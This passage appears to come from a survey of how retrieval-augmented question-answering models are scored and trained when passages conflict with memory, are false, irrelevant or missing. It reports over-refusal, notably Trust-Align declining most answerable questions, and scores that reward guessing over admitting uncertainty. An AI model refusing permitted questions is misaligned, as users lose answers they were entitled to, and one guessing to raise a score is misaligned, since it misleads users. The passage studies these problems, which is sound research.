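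Shaier and colleagues used exact match, which accepts a response only if it is the same string as the answer key. If the key is "Andy Burnham", the response "The Prime Minister is Andy Burnham" scores zero. T5-base had trained on thousands of SQuAD answers, which are short phrases copied from the passage, and had learned to return the phrase alone. GPT-4 had no such training, and the prompt didn't include an instruction to be brief.

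Exact match also decided which questions counted as known, so the fault affected every other column. GPT-4's known set was the 8.7% of questions that it answered in the key's exact words without a passage. With the right passage, it scored only 45.3% on those questions. It probably answered the rest correctly in different words. For the same reason, the gap between GPT-4's 13.4% and GPT-3.5's 0.4% may reflect how they phrase answers more than how well they read.

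*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for word overlap (F1) and 0.85 for the best judging model, Qwen 2.5 72B. Exact match rejects "93.5%" when the key is "93.5". On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match and 89.0% according to a judging model.

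Exact matching lowers some systems' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human grading for five systems. On Natural Questions, all five changed rank. The system that scored lowest under string matching, at 50.7%, came third under human grading, at 70.3%. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, both methods gave the same ranking.

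A looser rule accepts any response that contains the key, but it can accept wrong answers. *MemLens* (2026) notes that this inflates scores when a response's reasoning mentions the right answer. For example, if the key is "Andy Burnham", the rule would accept "The article names Andy Burnham, but the Prime Minister is Gordon Brown".

An evaluator can instead extract the final answer with a program or have a language model judge the whole response. Extraction suits answers with a fixed form. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) used text patterns to pick times and dates out of responses. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a program extracted the answers to several benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and a person reviewed the answers the program had marked wrong or unreadable.

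Free-form answers usually need a judge. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) had a judge mark short factual answers as correct or incorrect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the responses of four leading models into three grades. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to decide whether a response was an abstention.

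| Source | Method | Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Around the World in 24 Hours* | Extraction | Times and dates | At least 98% |
| *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* | Extraction | Mostly multiple-choice | 98.7% |
| Ellinger and Groh | Judge | Correctness | 92.7% |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Judge | Three grades | 90.1% to 93.4% |
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | Judge | Abstention | 84% |

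The table suggests using extraction where the answer's form allows it, but it doesn't prove that extraction is better in general, because the tasks differ. The judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant* was slightly lenient, but by a similar amount for each of the four models, so it ranked them in the same order as people did.

The low figure for abstention matters most for this scorecard, because several of its columns depend on whether the model refused. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the person did not. A stronger judge may do better. The one Thakur and colleagues used matched the majority of their annotators on 96% of labels. An evaluator should check the judge separately on abstentions, because a judge that agrees with people about right and wrong answers can still disagree with them about abstentions.

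Judges are also less reliable when an answer lists several items. Ho and colleagues found that judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.90 with human verdicts for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations. Asked which profession two people shared, one model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The reference answer was "actor", and the judge accepted the response but the human did not. A judge this lenient would reward a system that lists every name in a set of conflicting documents, so the judge's instructions need to state whether extra answers count as errors.

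### How the answer key changes the ranking

Even with perfect scoring, an evaluator must still choose which answer key to use. In an invented example, two systems use the same model, which can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory. One system, the copier, gives any answer that the context supports and otherwise abstains. The other, the rememberer, ignores the context and always answers from memory, so it gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong.

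Each system is given every question three times, once with a correct passage, once with a false one and once with an irrelevant one. We assume that the false passages never match the model's own mistakes. The table shows how many responses are correct under each rule.

| Rule | System | Correct passage | False passage | Irrelevant passage | Total out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-first | Copier | 100 | 100 | 40 | 240 |
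| Context-first | Rememberer | 60 | 0 | 100 | 160 |
| Truth-first | Copier | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Truth-first | Rememberer | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Context-only | Copier | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Context-only | Rememberer | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With irrelevant passages, the copier fails the context-first rule on the 60 known questions because it abstains. On the 40 unknown questions, either an abstention or an unchanged wrong answer satisfies the rule, so both systems pass.

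The copier wins under the context-first and context-only rules, and the rememberer wins under truth-first. Changing the mix of contexts can also reverse the ranking, even under the same rule. Under truth-first, the copier beats the rememberer when more than 60% of the contexts are correct. Under context-first, if there are equal numbers of correct and false passages, the rememberer beats the copier when more than about 54% of the contexts are irrelevant.

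Both systems are easy to simulate from stored closed-book answers and the answers written into the passages. Adding them to a scorecard as baselines shows how much a real system improves on always following one source.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

The truth-first rows give the copier nothing for abstaining, so it would have done better to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that guessing is the better strategy on any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns none, so a model should never abstain if the goal is the highest score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined grade this way.

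Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured the effect on three commercial retrieval products, one of them made by their company, CustomGPT.ai. Each product received the same 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 questions, so the right response to those was to decline. The penalty score adds 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 4 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. It also subtracts 4 for any answer to the 18 unsupported questions, even a true one.

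| Product | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when it answered | Answered the unsupported questions | Penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini led on accuracy and OpenAI on the penalty score. The products were almost equally reliable when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they answered without support.

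However, the penalty score both penalises errors and counts an answer as correct only if the documents support it. Gemini gave the true answer in 33 of its 53 attempts at the unsupported questions, and lost 4 points for each. If those answers counted as correct, OpenAI would still lead, but by about 0.87 to 0.85, so roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from requiring support in the documents. The difference between the two products also narrowly missed statistical significance after Do Rosario and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The prompts for the OpenAI and Gemini products included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but the prompt for the CustomGPT.ai product did not.

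A scoring rule can also give credit for a less precise answer. Ellinger and Groh, who study models that give a year when they are unsure of the day, score a correct date by how far it narrows down a 1,000-year span:

score = log(1,000 / width of the answer in years) / log(1,000 / width of one day in years)

Asked when Burnham became Prime Minister, a model would score 1 for "20 July 2026", about 0.73 for "July 2026", 0.54 for "2026", 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for "19 July 2026". Exact match would give "July 2026" no credit, but under this rule a model that remembers the month and not the day does better to give just the month than to guess the day or abstain.

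### Risk-coverage curves

Every score with a penalty depends on the size of the penalty, and different operators will want different sizes. A risk-coverage curve avoids choosing one. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, the evaluator:

1. collects an answer and a confidence score for every question;
2. sorts the answers from most to least confident;
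3. accepts only the most confident answer, then the top two, and so on, calculating the risk each time.

Suppose two systems, one cautious and one erratic, each get 6 out of 10 questions right. The cautious system is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while the erratic system's confidence is only weakly related to whether it is right.

| Coverage | Cautious system: wrong answers | Erratic system: wrong answers |
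|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 100% | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The cautious and erratic systems have the same accuracy. But an operator who can tolerate one wrong answer in five could let the cautious system answer the six questions it is most confident about and decline the rest. At the same coverage, the erratic system would get half its answers wrong (50% risk), so it would be useless to that operator.

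A system that decides for itself when to abstain gives one point on such a graph. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards it for admitting uncertainty. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its accuracy over all questions fell slightly, so a ranking by overall accuracy alone would place it below the original model.

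The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Setiawan's models scored 0.434 when the prompt allowed them to abstain, and 0.451 and 0.452 with the two added checks against closed-book answers. The checks greatly reduced the number of answers to misleading passages, but by this measure they did not improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

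An evaluator should draw a separate curve for each kind of context. A model may be unsure when the evidence is missing but very confident when a passage clearly states a wrong answer. On a combined curve, those confident mistakes would appear among the correct answers at low coverage, and a reader couldn't tell which kind of context had caused them. The curve isn't useful for contexts that call for abstention, because every answer is an error and the risk is 100% at any coverage. For these, the evaluator can instead report how often the model answers at the confidence threshold chosen for the other questions.

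## Whether prompting, training or decoding can satisfy every demand

A developer whose system scores badly on one behaviour can reword the prompt, train the model further or change how the program picks each word. Most of these remedies affect several behaviours. For example, making a model rely more on the passages it is given helps the out-of-date model change its answer to match the news about Burnham. It also makes the up-to-date model more likely to repeat a false page's claim that Gordon Brown is the Prime Minister.

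### Rewording the prompt

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) identifies opinion-based prompts and counterfactual demonstrations as the most effective prompting methods for making a model follow a passage. An opinion-based prompt presents the passage as somebody's statement and asks what that person thinks: "Bob said, 'Gordon Brown became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026.' Who is the Prime Minister in Bob's opinion?" Counterfactual demonstrations are worked examples, placed before the question, in which a passage contains a false fact and the answer repeats it.

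The opinion-based prompt works partly by changing the question to what Bob thinks. "Brown" correctly answers that question, so a model can say it without contradicting what it has learned. This suits an operator who wants the passage's answer, but if the program shows the user "Brown" without mentioning Bob, the user is given a false statement.

With current models, a short instruction can be enough. GPT-5.5 almost stopped following false sentences when Jeripity Venkata told it to use its own knowledge. However, the instruction applies to every question, so the out-of-date model would also keep the answer "Starmer" if it followed it, and the operator still has to know which source to trust.

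Prompts can also improve abstention. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the instruction to check for missing information did so, but it slightly reduced accuracy.

### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues used their name-swapping method as a remedy as well as a test. They took a training set in which each question came with one retrieved passage. For every passage that contained the answer, they added a copy that replaced the answer with another name, and they marked that name as correct. The copies enlarged the training set by about a quarter. A model that repeats the memorised answer gets the copies wrong, so it learns to take its answer from the passage.

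The table shows the effect on their T5 model. Accuracy is for unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, but with an answer seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with an answer never seen in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| From a different dataset, about news | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

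Accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose by 4 to 7 points, probably because the model stopped giving memorised answers to questions they didn't fit. Accuracy fell by 6 points on the training questions, where memorised answers had been helping. Because the swapped passages are false, the training also teaches a model to repeat whatever a passage claims.

Li and colleagues extended the idea to passages that don't answer the question. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, works as follows:

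1. Ask the untrained model every question without context and store its answers.
2. Have a T5 model invent a plausible wrong answer to each question, using a prompt that begins "Let's play a game of writing fake answers". Discard any that are too long or too close to the real answer.
3. Replace the real answer with the invented one throughout the passage.
4. Train the model on questions with relevant, altered, irrelevant and empty contexts, each with its own target.

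For the out-of-date model and the Prime Minister question, the targets would be:

| Context | Target |
|---|---|
| Relevant: the news about Burnham | Burnham (from context) |
| Altered: the passage about Brown | Brown (from context) |
| Irrelevant: the Civil Service passage | Starmer (irrelevant context) |
| Empty | Starmer (empty context) |

The main comparison was with "noisy" fine-tuning, where the target is the true answer whether or not the passage supports it, as in most question-answering datasets. The new targets made the largest PaLM model 24 times as likely to follow an altered passage and 6 times as successful at ignoring an irrelevant one.

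Those multiples are large partly because the noisy model performed so poorly. No rate can exceed 100%, so a 24-fold gain means the noisy model followed altered passages at most about 4% of the time. Compared with PaLM before any fine-tuning, the gain in ignoring irrelevant text was 1.6-fold.

The noise test is also looser than the training target. A model passes if fewer than half of the words in its answer appear in the irrelevant passage. A model that switched from "Starmer" to "Boris Johnson" after reading about the Civil Service would pass, although its answer should not have changed.

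Even so, these experiments are better evidence about the supposed trade-off between resisting noise and following new evidence than the 2024 experiment's correlations across six models, because Li and colleagues changed the training data and kept the model the same. Adding the altered passages made a model follow the context much more often and only slightly reduced its resistance to noise.

Cleaner training data helped even without altered passages. Li and colleagues used the model's own answers as training targets for irrelevant passages, filtered out passages of doubtful relevance and dropped TriviaQA, whose passages come from a search system. With these changes, a mid-sized PaLM model followed conflicting passages 52% of the time, up from 15%.

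Li and colleagues trained five models on thousands of false passages, and the models learned to use passages without memorising them. When the researchers asked the training questions again without context, the share of answers that matched the invented ones had risen by at most 1.1 percentage points in any model, and from 0.6% to 0.7% in the largest.

The method has no target for abstaining. Developers also have to rebuild the training set for every model, because the closed-book answers differ.

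*Context-DPO* (2024) uses preference training to make a model follow the passage more closely. This training shows the model two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of one relative to the other. The prompt contains a false passage; the preferred response reasons from it to the false answer, and the rejected response, which the paper calls "stubborn", gives the true one. This would train the wrong behaviour for a developer who wants truthful answers from the open web.

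### Training a model to give two answers

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues trained T5 models to write two answers at once, a "contextual" one from the passage and a "parametric" one from memory, rather than choose between the sources. The contextual target is the answer in the text when the passage is original or altered, and "unanswerable" when it is empty or random. The parametric target is always the dataset's original answer.

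The table gives results for the 11-billion-parameter model. The percentages refer to the contextual answer, which is the only answer in most rows.

| Passages used in training | Answers given | Correct, original passage | Correct, altered passage | Declined, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One | 79.3% | 66.8% | – |
| Original, altered | One | 80.7% | 79.6% | – |
| Original, empty, random | One | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
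| All four | One | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| All four | Two | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

The last two rows are almost identical, so the improvement came from the training passages, not from giving two answers. Adding empty and random passages also made the model follow altered ones more often, and adding altered passages made it much better at declining to answer when the passage was random.

With the original passages, the two-answer model was about a point less accurate than the ordinary model, partly because the scoring marked some correct answers wrong. Neeman and colleagues read the 73 questions that the two-answer model was marked wrong on and the ordinary model got right. In 14 of them, the two-answer model's answer was correct but worded differently, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". In another 8, the model declined to answer although the passage contained the answer.

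The answer labelled parametric did not come only from the model's weights, because its accuracy varied with the passage. It was right 31.1% of the time with an empty passage, 30.2% with a random one, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. The last figure is expected to be high, because both answers had the same target in training whenever the passage was original. The rise with altered passages suggests that the model used clues left in the text. For example, one altered passage says that John Locke sculpted the Pietà and painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, and the model gave "Michelangelo" as its parametric answer, perhaps because the unaltered details pointed to him.

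The passage can also introduce errors into the parametric answer, which is meant to come from the model's memory. When the passage named the Austrian neurologist Robert Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both its contextual and its parametric answer. The two answers were identical for 18.5% of altered passages.

Many of the correct parametric answers may also have come from the training set. When Neeman and colleagues kept only test questions whose answers never appeared in that set, accuracy with an empty passage fell from 31.1% to 7.4%. The training target may contribute to this drop. Neeman and colleagues train the model to give the true answer even when it never learned it, which encourages guessing, whereas Li and colleagues train a model to repeat its own closed-book answer.

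With this system, the passage may have influenced both the answer drawn from it and the answer from memory, but a user who sees "Burnham" from both sources would naturally take the agreement as confirmation. Asking the question again in a separate call, without the passage, prevents the passage from influencing the answer from memory, but requires running the model twice.

### Training a model to abstain

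Thakur and colleagues used DECLINECRAFT, their *Minecraft* benchmark, to test three models that had been trained to abstain. Two were versions of Trust-Align, trained on preference data to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what information is missing. All three started from Qwen2.5 models. The table gives results with one search. The attempt rates for the models without abstention training are calculated from their published accuracies.

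| Model | Correctly abstained, unanswerable questions | Attempted, answerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

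Trust-Align more than doubled the 3B model's rate of correct abstention but also cut its accuracy by more than half. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If 5% of questions are unanswerable, the training adds about 27 correct abstentions per 1,000 questions and loses about 250 correct answers.

A model can abstain more because it has become more cautious or because it has become better at telling which questions it can't answer. These can be roughly separated by comparing how much the odds of declining rise on answerable and unanswerable questions. General caution should multiply the odds by a similar factor for both, while better judgement should raise them more for unanswerable questions. For Trust-Align 3B, the odds rose about 15-fold on unanswerable questions and about 50-fold on answerable ones, so its refusals became less selective as well as more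 frequent.

Trust-Align 3B refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The study's 40 other set-ups averaged 65.7% accuracy on those 395 and 68.5% on all 700, so the refused questions were only slightly harder than usual. Trust-Align 3B was right on 52.2% of the questions it attempted, compared with 50.3% for the untrained model.

Thakur and colleagues point out that Trust-Align trained models to answer only from the context, whereas their benchmark also accepts answers from memory. That difference explains only a small part of the refusals. The search had put the right passage in the prompt for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the context-only rule perfectly would have attempted about 91% of them.

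Abstain-R1 did better, but most of its gain in correct abstention over the 3B model came from its prompt, which added 40 points without any training. Compared with the untrained model using the same prompt, training multiplied the odds of declining by about 2.3 on unanswerable questions and 1.2 on answerable ones. Training therefore improved the model's judgement about when to decline, even though the test used retrieved documents and its training had not.

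Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves a model along the trade-off between abstaining and answering, but not beyond it. They compare each model with the best combinations of the two that other models achieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking, abstained correctly as often as Abstain-R1 and attempted more of the answerable questions. Trust-Align had a slightly higher rate of correct abstention than either, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it reached that rate only by refusing most answerable questions. This is a demanding comparison for Abstain-R1, which has 3 billion parameters and did improve on the model it started from.

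### Rewarding the right choice of source

Reinforcement learning lets a model write its own responses and rewards the good ones. The method that Ma and colleagues build on, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this for each question:

1. The model writes several responses, five in their experiments.
2. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the target and 0 otherwise.
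3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

If one response in five is right, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the right response has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A kind of conflict that the model nearly always gets wrong therefore has little influence on its training.

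Researchers have adapted this approach to particular conflicts. KCR rewards a model for choosing one side when documents disagree. Trustworthy-Alignment rewards the passage's answer when it contradicts the model's memory. Knowledgeable-R1 trains three policies, or ways of answering, and compares their advantages to teach the model when to follow the context and when to rely on memory. Trustworthy-Alignment and Knowledgeable-R1 can reward opposite answers to the same misleading passage, so which method scores better depends partly on which answer the test counts as correct.

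Ma and colleagues compared these methods on ConflictBANK, a benchmark with both kinds of conflict. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the target answer.

| Training | Conflicts between documents | Conflicts with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on both kinds together | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment | 77.8 | 73.3 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
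| GRPO on document conflicts, then memory conflicts | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO on memory conflicts, then document conflicts | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Knowledgeable-R1 did better than ordinary GRPO on memory conflicts but worse on document conflicts. Training on one kind of conflict and then the other didn't solve this, because the model got worse at whichever kind it had learned first.

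Ma and colleagues' method, ReCon, trains on both kinds at once and tracks the average size of the advantages for each. When the average for one kind falls behind, ReCon returns to questions of that kind on which every response failed. It picks a promising failed response, goes back to a point where the model's uncertainty jumped, and has the model generate new continuations from there. This gives the model a better chance of finding a right answer to learn from.

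The higher score on memory conflicts came from directing the extra attempts at the neglected kind of failure, not just from making more attempts. When Ma and colleagues used the same number of extra attempts on failures of either kind, the model scored 82.3 on document conflicts but only 74.2 on memory conflicts. These results are good evidence that one model can improve on both behaviours at once, at least among models with three to eight billion parameters.

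The reward still gives no credit for abstaining unless the target answer is itself a refusal, so it encourages guessing, as plain accuracy scores do. A developer could subtract points for wrong answers, but would then need to measure again how often the model withholds an answer it should give.

### Changing how the program picks each word

Context-aware decoding (CAD) needs no training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it to amplify the difference that the context makes. At each step, the program runs the model with the context and without it, and scores every possible next word:

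score = p(with context) × [p(with context) / p(without context)]^α

It then rescales the scores so they add up to 1. α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the out-of-date model can choose between only two words, and the news about Burnham raises his probability from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary decoding would still pick "Starmer". With α = 1, the result changes:

| Word | Without context | With context | Score | Probability under CAD |
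|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Burnham | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6 | 0.8 |

Shi and colleagues found context-aware decoding (CAD) particularly effective at overriding a model's knowledge when the context contradicted it. CAD also raised LLaMA's factual accuracy score on summaries by 14.3%.

The formula does not account for whether the context is true. With "Burnham" in place of "Starmer" and "Brown" in place of "Burnham", the numbers in the table describe the up-to-date model reading the false passage. CAD then turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In tests by Pham Van and Tran, false contexts led Llama to answer wrongly more often with CAD than with ordinary decoding, and more often still with AdaCAD. Across all four kinds of context in their benchmark, CAD scored 16.3 and the plain reader scored 27.5.

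The formula also suggests that noise can mislead CAD more easily than ordinary decoding. In the two-word example, ordinary decoding abandons a correct answer only if a distracting passage lowers its probability from 0.9 to below 0.5. CAD with α = 1 abandons it if the passage lowers that probability to below 0.75.

CAD can lower accuracy even when the passage is right. In *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024) compared it with ordinary decoding on five large models and three datasets. CAD scored lower in all fifteen comparisons, including those on the two datasets whose passages were known to contain the answer. With Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 31.4%. The scoring required an exact match, so some of that drop may come from changes in wording.

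Zhao and colleagues' contrastive method starts from the model's closed-book prediction, adds support from a relevant passage and subtracts support from an irrelevant one. One version sets the strength of this adjustment at each word by comparing the model's confidence with and without the relevant passage. Unlike AdaCAD's measure, this comparison can favour either the passage or the model's own knowledge. With Llama 2 70B, this version beat ordinary decoding on TriviaQA (81.7% against 76.1%) and PopQA (44.3% against 42.7%), but not on Natural Questions (55.2% against 56.1%). A clearly written false passage could still make the model confident in it, and the tests included no deliberately false passages.

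CAD also takes about twice the computation and needs the model's next-word probabilities. Operators who use a model through a company's service often can't get those probabilities, so they usually have to either reword the prompt or switch models.

### The remedies against the behaviours

Developers can combine some of these remedies. Neeman and colleagues got better results from mixing altered, empty and random passages than from using fewer kinds, and ReCon improved results on both conflicts at once. The hardest demand is to accept true updates while rejecting falsehoods that look the same, and more training of this kind won't supply the information needed to tell them apart. Pham Van and Tran's calibrated system gets some of that information from the operator's estimate of how often contexts are right. Setiawan's check against the closed-book answer uses only the model's memory, and it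 withheld answers to half of the questions the model could answer from good passages.

The table summarises the effects. A dash marks a behaviour that the experiments described here did not measure for that remedy.

| Remedy | Passage contradicts memory | Passage is irrelevant | Documents disagree | Neither source has the answer | Passage is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Follows whichever source they name, in the strongest models | Better if they name memory | Better if they name the type of conflict | Better, with a small loss of accuracy | Depends on the wording |
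| Swapped names (Longpre and colleagues) | Follows the passage, true or false | – | – | – | Better on unfamiliar questions, worse on training questions |
| Four kinds of target (Li and colleagues) | Follows the passage, true or false | Better | – | Trained to keep its guess | Similar |
| Two answers (Neeman and colleagues) | Gives both, but the passage affects the answer from memory | Declines to answer from random text | – | Declines from the passage, guesses from memory | About 1 point worse |
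| Trust-Align | – | – | – | Better, with many needless refusals | Much worse |
| Abstain-R1 | – | – | – | Better, mostly because of its prompt | Slightly worse |
| ReCon | Better | – | Better | – | – |
| Context-aware decoding | Follows the passage more, true or false | – | – | – | Worse in the tests by Zhao and colleagues |
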